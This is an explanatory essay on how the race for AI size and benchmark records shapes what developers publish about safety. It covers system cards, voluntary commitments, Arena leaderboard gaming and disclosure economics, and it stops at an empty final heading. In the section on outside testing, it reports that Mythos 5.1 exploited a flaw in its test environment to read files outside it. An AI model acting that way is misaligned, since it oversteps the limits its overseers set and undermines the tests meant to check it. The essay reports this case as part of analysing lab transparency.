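# How the race for AI records affects what labs publish about safety

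## What do developers announce when they release a model, and what documents come with it?

An AI model is a program trained on large amounts of text, images or other data to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. Companies release new models several times a year, and most releases come with a claim about how good the model is. A record announcement is a public claim that a model is the largest, or scores highest, in the world, in a country or in a class. OpenAI's 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, is typical. It presents the model of that name as the most intelligent and best aligned in the world ("aligned" means, roughly, that it behaves as its makers intend). It reports scores of 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 100% on a test of hacking skill.

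If developers publish their safety tests, evaluation methods and training details at all, they mostly do so in longer documents separate from the announcement. Whether developers leave such details out and whether the race for records is the reason are separate questions.

### Size and scores

Developers measure a model's size by its parameter count, the number of adjustable values set during training. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or a piece of one), so they have both a total and an active parameter count. For example, a model might have 1,000 billion parameters divided into blocks, with a routing component that picks a few blocks for each token. If those few blocks hold 50 billion parameters between them, the model has 50 billion active parameters. It needs enough memory for all 1,000 billion, but the computation for each token is closer to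 that of a model with 50 billion. A developer that wants to claim a size record has a reason to quote the total because it is the larger number.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that people use to score and compare models. The mathematics problems in OpenAI's post, for instance, come from a benchmark called FrontierMath. A score applies only to a model under particular conditions, such as the tools it had and how long it could work. Two days after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it corrected the effort setting it had reported for Fable 5's best result on a benchmark called Vending-Bench from "max" to "high".

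A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark scores or user votes. On Chatbot Arena, which researchers in Berkeley opened in 2023, visitors type a question, read two answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes.

Scores can also be too high because of train-test overlap, which is the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Suppose a model could solve half the questions on a 100-question test without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to 30. It gets those 30 right, plus half of the other 70, and scores 65 instead of 50. Outsiders cannot correct for this without knowing what was in the training data. Web search creates a similar problem, since a model may find the answers online.

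### The documents

Up to five kinds of document accompany a release. The launch post is a web page for customers and the press. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is a typical example. Near the top, Anthropic credits the models with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes. It then gives the price, and discusses safety and alignment after the sections on performance and science. A benchmark table usually appears in the post, with the new model in one column and its rivals in the others. The rivals' figures often come from the rivals themselves. Anthropic said in its report on the previous version of these models, published two months earlier, that it generally takes such figures from other developers' published results or from public leaderboards, so two numbers in one row may reflect different test conditions.

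A technical report describes for engineers how the developer built and trained the model. A system card (some companies say "model card") describes the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Some companies add a shorter summary. Alongside the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a safety overview, which includes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In that simulation, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model.

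A developer's safety framework covers many models and sets out in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous to release without further protection, and what that protection would be. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they share features such as capability thresholds, security for the model's parameters and limits on how the company deploys the model. A good system card applies the framework to one model and shows whether the company thinks the model has crossed each threshold.

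### From model card to system card

The system card developed from the model card, a much shorter document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages under nine headings, including intended use, evaluation data, training data and ethical considerations. Commercial face-recognition systems had failed on darker-skinned women, and buyers had no way to find this out beforehand. To reveal such bias, the card centered on scores broken down by group. The paper's two worked examples were a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments.

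Mitchell and colleagues conceded that training data "may not be possible to provide in practice" and that a card should not force a company to reveal proprietary techniques. Both concessions have lasted. They also expected competition to encourage developers to fill in cards, because buyers could then compare models and choose well.

Meta took the step from model cards to system cards, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025). Meta argued that risk arises in the whole product, including its data and interface, and its 22 cards explain to ordinary users how systems such as the Facebook and Instagram feeds work. Today's system cards owe more to OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compared eight release documents, starting with that card, and found that they had become public arguments for releasing a model.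 In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI relied on examples of harm and acknowledged that its safeguards were brittle. By the time of GPT-4o, it was grading each risk. In its 124-page card for Claude 4, Anthropic explained that it could not rule out a dangerous level of weapons-related capability in its larger model and had therefore applied stronger protections. Google split the same kind of material for Gemini 3 Pro among a short card, a risk report and a supplement on methods, so page counts are a poor measure of openness.

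Still, these documents have grown considerably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, with about 30 on catastrophic risks, nearly 50 on alignment and 40 on capabilities. The account of training takes up less than a page. Anthropic describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets and machine-generated text, and gives no parameter count or figure for computing power. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) saw no meaningful change to that summary in the next card, which appeared in November. The added pages have therefore gone to tests, and Anthropic, one of the companies that competes hardest on benchmark scores, does not advertise its models' size.

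Most cards look nothing like this. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) on the repository Hugging Face. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 (75.2%) had fields about safety. Many of those fields held only a general warning that the model may generate harmful content, with no description of how anyone had tested it. The developer's identity predicted how much a card covered, but the number of downloads did not. This is some evidence against the early hope that buyers would reward good cards, though Chae and colleagues measured depth by counting keywords, a crude method.

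### Six safety-relevant details

A page count cannot settle whether a developer has been open, so it helps to have a fixed list of what to look for.

| Detail | What a reader cannot judge without it |
|---|---|
| Test results | Whether the model showed a dangerous ability, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon |
| Test methods | Whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard |
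| Outside testers | Whether anyone without a stake in the launch reached the same result |
| Safeguards and their measured effect | How much danger remains in the product that people actually use |
| Training data | Whether benchmark scores reflect skill or train-test overlap |
| Training compute | How much computing power went into the model, and whether it falls under laws that apply above a set amount |

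How a model was tested matters a great deal but is easy to overlook. In the system card for its reasoning model o1, OpenAI warned that its tests gave a lower bound on risk, because better prompting or longer runs might bring out more ability. Without such a warning, readers will tend to treat the score as an upper limit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that public documents rarely give the exact test conditions, or enough detail to tell whether a company softened or withheld bad findings.

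Outside testing is a partial remedy. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its September card itself but also brought in external testers, one of whom caught Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and published it. Companies don't have to publish such findings, and Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of tests that rely on their private information.

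Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so testing one gives readers only limited information about the other. Samadi credits Meta with handling this well in its report on Muse Spark. Meta judged that the model without safeguards probably posed a high risk in chemistry and biology, then argued separately that its safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level, so readers can question each claim.

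A company that finds a prompt that defeats its safeguards, or a set of laboratory steps that works, should not publish it, but can usually publish the conclusion. For example, Anthropic states that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, which it can disclose without explaining how to make one. Trade secrets are a harder case because the company that benefits from the secrecy also decides what counts as secret. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, and propose that independent auditors inspect them under secure conditions and publish their conclusions.

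### What companies promised to publish

Before any law required such reports, companies made two sets of voluntary promises. On July 21, 2023, the US government announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the company's safety tests, significant limitations in performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Companies need to report evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". They also promise to disclose their safety procedures, but the commitments do not mention training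 data or training compute.

The promise applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every leading model since then qualifies. If it means the date of each release, only models that beat everything then available qualify. On that second reading, a company that announces its new model as the most powerful in the world is committed, by its own description, to publishing a report on it. Neither reading covers models that a company uses only internally.

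The second set of commitments came at the AI Seoul Summit on May 21, 2024. *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (UK government, 2024) names sixteen signatories, including Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its only dated promise is that each company will publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. On individual models, the signatories affirm that they will "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", but the text omits the White House list of what a report should include.

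They also promise to be transparent with the public about how they assess risks, and to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part. But they may withhold anything that would make harm more likely or give away "sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The text names no one outside the company to weigh commercial sensitivity against societal benefit. It does say that companies should share the withheld detail with trusted bodies, including their home governments, as appropriate.

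*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by December 2025. All twelve companies on METR's list are Seoul signatories. The eight signatories missing from the list are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai.

### When a detail is missing

A gap in a system card can have three causes, which are easy to confuse. The company may never have run the test, in which case even the company doesn't know the result, and that is a bigger problem than the gap in the card. Or the company may have run the test and withheld the result, so its staff know something about the model that its users do not. This is easier to defend when publishing the result would help people misuse the model than when the score is just embarrassing. Or the company may publish the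 result late, as Google did in 2025 with the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so people use the model in the meantime without that information.

On launch day an outsider cannot tell these cases apart. Even a card published a month later leaves some doubt, because the company may have run the tests before the launch and been slow to write them up, or may have run them only after people began to ask. The dates of the tests would show which happened. The voluntary promises don't help much either, because companies did not commit in either set to disclosure at launch, meaning publication on or before the day a model becomes available. A company that publishes its report weeks later has still kept to the letter of both.

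## Why do size and benchmark records bring prestige to companies and governments?

Records are useful to people who have to decide quickly which developers matter. A record fits in one line, and someone who has never heard of a benchmark can still understand "largest" or "first", whereas a system card takes hours to read and some training to judge.

### Who rewards a record

The press usually responds first. On June 1, 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute sponsored by China's science ministry and the city of Beijing, announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. The same day, Du (2021) reported in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI with a model of 1.75 trillion parameters* that BAAI had "just toppled OpenAI". Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* described the model as roughly ten times the size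 of GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time.

Investors follow the same news. In January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of an AI conference in Shanghai, that DeepSeek still has no conventional business model. They attribute its valuation to its reputation as a national champion and to the expectation that the state will support it.

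Customers can weigh a model's benchmark score against its price. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, compares OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both scored 47 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but GPT-5.2 cost $4.81 per million tokens and Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20. A developer without a famous name can win business by matching a rival's score at a lower price, if buyers trust the score.

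Officials want to know whether their country is ahead, and few figures are as easy to find as model sizes and benchmark scores. Luong also compares the two countries by model size, putting xAI's Grok 4 at an estimated 1.7 to 3 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1 trillion. In China, records may also help officials' careers. Graylin and colleagues report that regional leaders there are judged on jobs, business and tax growth, social stability and "innovation output", and a record-setting model from a local lab is presumably easy to count as innovation output. Researchers probably also prefer to join a leading lab, though this is harder to document than a share price.

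### Prestige among states

Governments paid for visible firsts long before AI. In *The Price of Prestige*, Gilady explains such spending with the economist Thorstein Veblen's 1899 argument that people buy some goods because they are expensive. Gilady argues that states do the same with space programmes, weapons they cannot maintain and even foreign aid. The benefit depends on rank, so an achievement loses value when many others can afford it. A review of the book for the Independent Institute gives the example of UN peacekeeping. In 1990 the top three contributing countries were Canada, Finland and Austria. By 2018 they were Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Rwanda, which Gilady explains by arguing that taking part had become too cheap to set a middle power apart.

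A record earns prestige if outsiders can see it, can compare it with a rival's and already treat the comparison as a contest. After the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, a US government survey found that 78% of Britons thought the Soviet Union led in space and 7% thought the United States did. President Kennedy asked about several responses, including a laboratory in space and a flight around the Moon, and NASA advised that only a crewed landing offered a sure chance of winning. Kennedy also understood that cost alone doesn't bring prestige. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, he said everybody told him that a $125 million particle accelerator at Stanford put the country first in the world, but "nobody knows anything about it".

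AI records meet these conditions well. A parameter count or a score is a single number, and journalists were already describing a race in 2021. Developers can also pick a contest they expect to win, as Kennedy did, and almost any model holds some record if its developer defines the class narrowly enough. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), a study of 26 large Chinese models, lists Zidong Taichu as the world's first model to combine images, language and audio, and ERNIE 3.0 Titan as the largest Chinese dense model of its time (a dense model uses all its parameters for every token).

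The theory fits AI less well on cost. Gilady's examples are expenses that look wasteful, but companies sell AI models and governments expect them to raise productivity. Prestige can therefore only be part of the motive. DeepSeek also became famous partly because R1 was cheap, and a low cost should not add to the prestige of a Veblen good. People admired R1's high performance on limited means while the United States was restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

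### The parameter race

From 2020 to 2023, many record announcements were about size. Researchers had found that models improved predictably as they grew, so the parameter count was a rough proxy for ability. KDnuggets' *Five Key Facts About Wu Dao 2.0* (2021) traces the early records from OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, through Microsoft's Turing NLG, with 17 billion, to GPT-3. The table lists some of the models that followed. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token.

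| Announced | Model | Developer | Parameters | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | Dense |
| January 2021 | Switch Transformer | Google | 1.6 trillion | Mixture of experts |
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | 207 billion | Dense |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 204 billion | Dense |
| June 2021 | Wu Dao 2.0 | BAAI | 1.75 trillion | Mixture of experts |
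| October 2021 | M6-10T | Alibaba | 10 trillion | Mixture of experts |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | Dense |
| April 2022 | BaGuaLu | Tsinghua University, BAAI and partners | 14.5 trillion | Mixture of experts |
| September 2023 | Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute, United Arab Emirates | 180 billion | Dense |

Several of these models were slightly larger than GPT-3. HyperCLOVA was 17% larger, and Naver could present it as a Korean model bigger than OpenAI's. Falcon 180B was only 3% larger, but anyone could download it. Megatron-Turing had less than a third as many parameters as Wu Dao, but it held the size record for dense models.

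Parameter counts were also becoming easier to raise. By Ding and Xiao's figures, M6-10T had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but took less than a fiftieth of the computation to train. Alibaba trained it on 512 chips for ten days. A feat that had set a few rich organisations apart was now within reach of many more, much as had happened with peacekeeping.

A large model could also be a poorly trained one. Huawei's team stopped training PanGu-α after 40 billion tokens, while OpenAI had trained the smaller GPT-3 on about 300 billion. In March 2022 the London lab DeepMind reported that its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed its own Gopher, with 280 billion, because it had trained Chinchilla on over four times as much text. Ding and Xiao say the race for size eased after that.

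### What BAAI published about Wu Dao 2.0

Wu Dao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times GPT-3's 175 billion. But GPT-3 used all of its parameters for each token and Wu Dao 2.0 did not, so the ratio is a poor guide to the computation behind each answer. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*, a feature from the university whose professor Jie Tang led the project, repeats the tenfold comparison without mentioning this difference.

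Ding and Xiao consider Wu Dao 2.0 overhyped. The name covered a family of models, and no paper clearly describes the one with 1.75 trillion parameters. *FastMoE*, which appeared in March 2021, before the launch, describes the software for training very large mixture-of-experts models. Other papers describe the image generator CogView, with 4 billion parameters; the picture-and-text model WenLan 2.0, with 5.3 billion; and the language model CPM-2, whose largest version has 198 billion, about a ninth of the advertised 1.75 trillion.

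BAAI released a dataset called WuDaoCorpora, with 2.3 terabytes of cleaned Chinese material and 300 gigabytes of English. *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023), a survey, puts the training data for BAAI's flagship model at 4.9 terabytes of images and text and describes the details as unknown. It also repeats BAAI's report that the model matched or beat the best results on nine benchmarks. Ding and Xiao caution that some of these scores may not be comparable with GPT-3's because the testers worded their questions differently.

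Ding and Xiao found that half of the 26 projects they studied discussed ethics or governance, and they cite the WenLan 2.0 paper, which discusses the risk of fake news. That paper describes only a component of the flagship model, with a tiny fraction of its advertised parameters. Tsinghua University's feature on the flagship covers its size, the poetry it writes and its possible customers, but mentions no safety tests. Today's kind of system card did not exist in 2021, so a fairer comparison is with OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which had a long section on misuse, bias and energy use.

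So the model that set the record had much less documentation than the smaller models related to it. It is less clear that the race caused this, because rivalry also pushed BAAI to publish. Ding and Xiao describe heavy pressure on the institute to publish as many papers as the top labs, and link this pressure to a 200-page literature review from 2022 that turned out to contain more than ten plagiarised sections.

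### Why closed labs stopped giving sizes

OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count but not GPT-4's. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". In a *Fortune* report on the launch (Kahn, 2023), Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the secrecy was mainly about competition, because OpenAI did not want rivals to replicate its work quickly. He presented safety as a reason that would become important once models were more capable.

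OpenAI withheld two safety-relevant details, its training data and training compute, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, named competition as the main reason. That is unusually direct evidence about motive. However, Sutskever was talking about rivals copying the model, which is a different worry from losing a record. The document that withheld these details also included a long system card, so OpenAI was much more secretive about how it built the model than about what its safety testers found.

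OpenAI continued to compete on test scores. It reported that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% and scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, where the best earlier language model under similar conditions had scored 70.7%. OpenAI also checked whether test questions had appeared in the training data, though outsiders have to take those checks on trust. It scored the exams with and without the questions GPT-4 had seen in training and reported the lower score, and it dropped the BIG-bench benchmark after finding parts of it in the training data.

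Luong explains the wider secrecy similarly, saying that closed labs guard their training know-how, infrastructure and data mix as trade secrets because these give them their advantage. They can still boast about relative size. In February 2025, OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model to date without saying how large it was.

Open-weight developers can't keep a model's size secret, because anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters. Users also need the figure to work out how much memory to buy. In Luong's 2026 list of leading Chinese open models, Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters with 32 billion active, and MiniMax's models have 230 billion with 10 billion active. The low active counts are also selling points, because they make a model cheap to run. Developers can disclose the size of a closed model too, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max.

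### How rankings took over

With sizes missing for many of the leading American models, buyers and journalists relied more on rankings of performance. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, converts its visitors' votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that people also use to rate players in sport and online games. The method estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and gives more credit for beating a strong opponent. If model A's score is *d* points above model B's, the share of votes that A should win against B is

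1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 100 points means the higher-rated model should win 64% of the time, while a lead of 11 points means it should win less than 52%. Few users would notice the smaller gap, but it can determine which company can announce first place. Google took the top position on November 14, 2024, OpenAI took it on November 20, and Google regained it the next day.

For its main index, Artificial Analysis runs a set of benchmarks on each model, rather than collecting votes, and combines the results into one number. That number depends on which tests and weights Artificial Analysis chooses. Publishing a system card or measuring safeguards does not improve a developer's position in either ranking.

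### Private testing and selective reporting

Companies can improve their place on Arena by choosing what to reveal. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million head-to-head comparisons and records of 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately, then published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena later complained that Meta had not made clear that its public Llama 4 entry was customised to please voters.

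Private testing can raise a company's score even when the versions it tests are equally good, because each score rests on a limited number of votes and is partly luck. If a company tests ten such versions, some will score above their true level, and the company can publish the highest. Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site with two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

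Arena disputes how much this matters. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points with 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points with 20 versions in another. Arena objects that the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes come in. It also points out that the two identical copies scored within each other's margins of error, and says that any developer may test privately. Most of Singh's team worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the site, as they acknowledge.

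Arena is probably right that luck has little effect on a score after thousands of votes. But it considers a higher score fair as long as voters really prefer that version, no matter how many others the company tried. Willison objects that Arena's first response ignored the incentive this gives companies to enter dozens of versions and quietly withdraw the weak ones. The public could also use the withdrawn scores to judge how reliably a company builds good models.

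Frequent testing also gives a company data. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers may fit their models to the kinds of question popular on Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replies that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to live votes.

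Arena did plan one reform. If a developer tests more than ten versions in parallel, Arena will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model receives 2,000 new votes. Arena kept its policy of publishing results only for models the public can use, so the discarded scores stay hidden. These scores measure capability, and Singh and colleagues did not examine whether the same companies are as selective about safety results.

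### When a record contest goes quiet

The TOP500 list, an older contest of this kind, has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993 by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations. Operators decide whether to submit their machines. Computers from China, the main challenger to the United States, held first place from 2013 to 2018, and by 2019 China had more than 200 of the 500 entries. Chinese centres then largely stopped submitting their fastest machines.

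In May 2022 the American computer Frontier became the first on the list to pass exascale, or a billion billion operations a second. A month earlier, the team behind BaGuaLu had presented a model trained on the New Generation Sunway, a Chinese machine that Ding and Xiao describe as reaching exascale. The Sunway's operators had not submitted it to the list, passing up what might have been a world first, but researchers kept publishing work that used the machine.

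Western specialists, including Jack Dongarra, a founder of the TOP500 list of supercomputers, think China stopped submitting its fastest machines mainly because of US trade restrictions. In 2015 Washington blocked sales of Intel chips to Chinese supercomputing centres, and in April 2021 it put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations on a trade blacklist. A high ranking could attract further sanctions. This explanation is an inference by outsiders, but it fits the timing. It suggests that a government may give up a record it would like to claim if the publicity would do it too much harm.

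Chinese AI companies have mostly done the opposite so far, publishing their models' parameters and seeking users abroad. That may change. Graylin and colleagues cite press reports from July 2026 that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced models, after officials had met with companies to discuss restricting foreign access to the most capable ones. But lab leaders at the Shanghai conference said the government had not pressed them to close their models.

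## How could a race for records change what developers publish?

A company that wants a record has to publish the score or parameter count behind it, but a record doesn't require it to leave out a safety test. Anyone who blames the race for an omission has to explain how the race would cause it. Economists have several theories that could explain this, most of them decades old and originally about building contractors, diamond sellers or publicly traded companies. Not all of them predict that companies will withhold information.

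### Effort follows the score

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what happens when an employer wants two things from a worker and can measure only one. They begin with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the tests did not cover.

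The formal version concerns a contractor renovating a house. The contractor divides effort between *t*₁, care that the homeowner cannot measure, and *t*₂, work that the homeowner can measure, such as finishing on time. The contractor's cost of effort, C(*t*₁ + *t*₂), depends only on the total, so an hour of either is equally burdensome. The contractor is content to work up to a certain number of hours without extra pay. A job done with no care is worth nothing to the homeowner, even if it is finished on time.

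On a fixed wage, the contractor works those hours and has no preference about how to divide them between punctuality and care, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, each hour moved from care to punctuality earns the contractor more money and takes no extra effort, so the contractor moves them all. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the homeowner should offer a fixed wage and no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

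In the AI case, the developer takes the contractor's place, and customers, investors and officials take the homeowner's. They can easily see a benchmark score but not how thorough a safety test was. A bigger reward for records should therefore draw staff and computing power away from safety tests and from writing them up, leaving the company with little to put in its system card.

The result is so extreme because this version of the model treats hours as interchangeable. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks where work on one makes the other easier, and then rewarding the measured task does less harm. Some safety work fits this case. Engineers who can get the best coding benchmark score out of an AI model can use the same skill to test how well it writes attacks on software. That skill is much less useful for testing whether the model's safeguards hold up against a determined user. So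 the race should take more time away from tests of safeguards than from tests of dangerous capability.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A separate safety team protects its members from chasing benchmark bonuses, but someone still has to divide the computing budget between that team and the others. A fixed wage is harder to apply to AI companies, because no single employer sets their rewards.

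### The cost of waiting

A company may run all its tests and still not have the report ready when the model is. If rivals are close behind, waiting for the report puts the record at risk. Let V be the value of the record to the company, and suppose that a rival may take it at a constant rate of *r* per day. The chance that no rival has taken it after *t* days is e^(−*rt*), so a wait of *t* days costs the company, on average,

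V(1 − e^(−*rt*)).

For example, if V = 100 and *r* = 0.02, a rival arrives after 50 days on average. If the report needs another 14 days, *rt* = 0.28 and e^(−0.28) is about 0.76, so waiting lowers the record's expected value by about 24. The company will wait only if it values having the report on launch day at least about a quarter as much as the record.

The answer depends heavily on *r*. At 0.002, the same two-week wait loses less than 3 of the 100. At the pace of November 2024, when first place on Chatbot Arena changed hands twice in a week, it would lose 98. That week was unusually hectic, so it is a poor guide to the normal rate.

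The loss from waiting also depends on where the prestige comes from. If the company wants the headline on the day, V stays the same however soon a rival breaks the record, but if it wants time at the top, V shrinks as the race speeds up. Suppose each day at the top is worth 2. With *r* = 0.02, the record lasts 50 days on average and is worth 100, as before. With *r* = 0.2, it lasts five days on average and is worth 10, so a two-week wait can lose the company only about 9. A faster race therefore increases the loss from waiting for a company that wants headlines, but not necessarily for one that wants a long lead.

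Fear of losing a record can explain a late report much better than a missing one. After the announcement, finishing the report no longer puts the record at risk. Staff can also write most of the report while they are still testing the model, so *t* is only the extra days it needs once everything else is ready. Fear of losing the record can therefore explain a delay of a week or two, but not one of several months.

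### Silence as bad news

According to a well-known argument, companies will publish their results even if no law requires it, because readers will take silence as an admission of bad results. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can reveal as little as he likes, but cannot lie. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because if it held seven he would have said seven. If he says nothing, they should assume that the box is empty. So he does best to state the exact number, unless it is zero, which buyers will infer even if he stays silent. Grossman argues that this works even for a monopolist, who has no rivals to force him to disclose.

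Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman reveals everything. Milgrom states that this requires communication to cost nothing and the buyer to be able to detect withholding.

The argument can be applied to AI by scoring each company's safety from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely. If nobody publishes, readers assume that each company is average, at 0.5. Companies above 0.5 then gain by publishing. The average of those still silent falls to 0.25, so companies above 0.25 publish too, and so on down to the worst. Readers would then treat a missing test result as the worst possible result, so hardly any company would leave one out. Most developers publish much less than this. Many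 model cards on Hugging Face give no safety information beyond a general warning about harmful content.

One problem is that readers cannot check everything developers publish. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which a buyer can easily verify, with a doctor's boast of being "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as the best aligned model in the world is closer to the doctor's boast. Many results in system cards fall in between. They are precise, but outsiders often cannot repeat the test on the same version of the model under the same conditions.

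The argument also requires customers to care about safety. Grossman's buyers want apples and will pay for each one. If a developer's customers will not pay more for a safer model or switch to one, a good safety score brings no reward and the argument does not apply.

### When publishing has a price

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that a fixed cost of disclosure is enough to break the argument. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of slides from Stanford, gives a simple version. A company with quality *x* publishes only if *x* is at least some threshold T, where

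T − *c* = E[*x* | *x* ≤ T].

The left side of the equation is what a company exactly at the threshold gets by publishing, which is its true quality minus the cost *c*. The right side is what it gets by staying silent, which is the average quality of all companies below the threshold. If quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, that average is T/2, so T − *c* = T/2 and T = 2*c*.

With a cost of 0.1, for example, companies below 0.2 stay silent and readers credit them with 0.1, the group's average. A company at 0.2 that published would also end up with 0.1 once the cost is subtracted. With a cost of 0.3, 60% of companies stay silent, and at 0.5 nobody publishes. The silent share is twice the cost because the better companies in the silent group raise its average, which benefits the worst. Readers know that silent companies tend to be worse and judge them correctly on average, but cannot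 tell which are the worst.

The race can affect what companies publish by raising *c*. In the illustration above, waiting two weeks for a safety report lost a company 24 when the record was worth 100. If a perfect reputation for safety is also worth 100, *c* is 0.24 and just under half of companies launch without a report. If that reputation is worth only 50, *c* rises to 0.49 and about 98% launch without one. They do so because of how much more the audience rewards a record than a good safety result, and no one in this example is dishonest or confused.

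Smith also points out that a company that doesn't yet know its own results would prefer to commit to never publishing. Publishing moves esteem from one company to another without raising the average, and each company that publishes incurs *c*. The public, however, may want companies to publish, since people can use safety results for more than ranking companies, for instance to decide whether a hospital should adopt a model.

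More companies do not necessarily mean more information. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosure is costly, one party's disclosure can reduce another's incentive to disclose, and adding more parties can leave the audience worse off. Two AI companies that know of the same weakness in large models might each leave the other to publish it. The paper also finds that when concealment is costly instead, one party's openness can encourage another's.

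### Did the company run the test?

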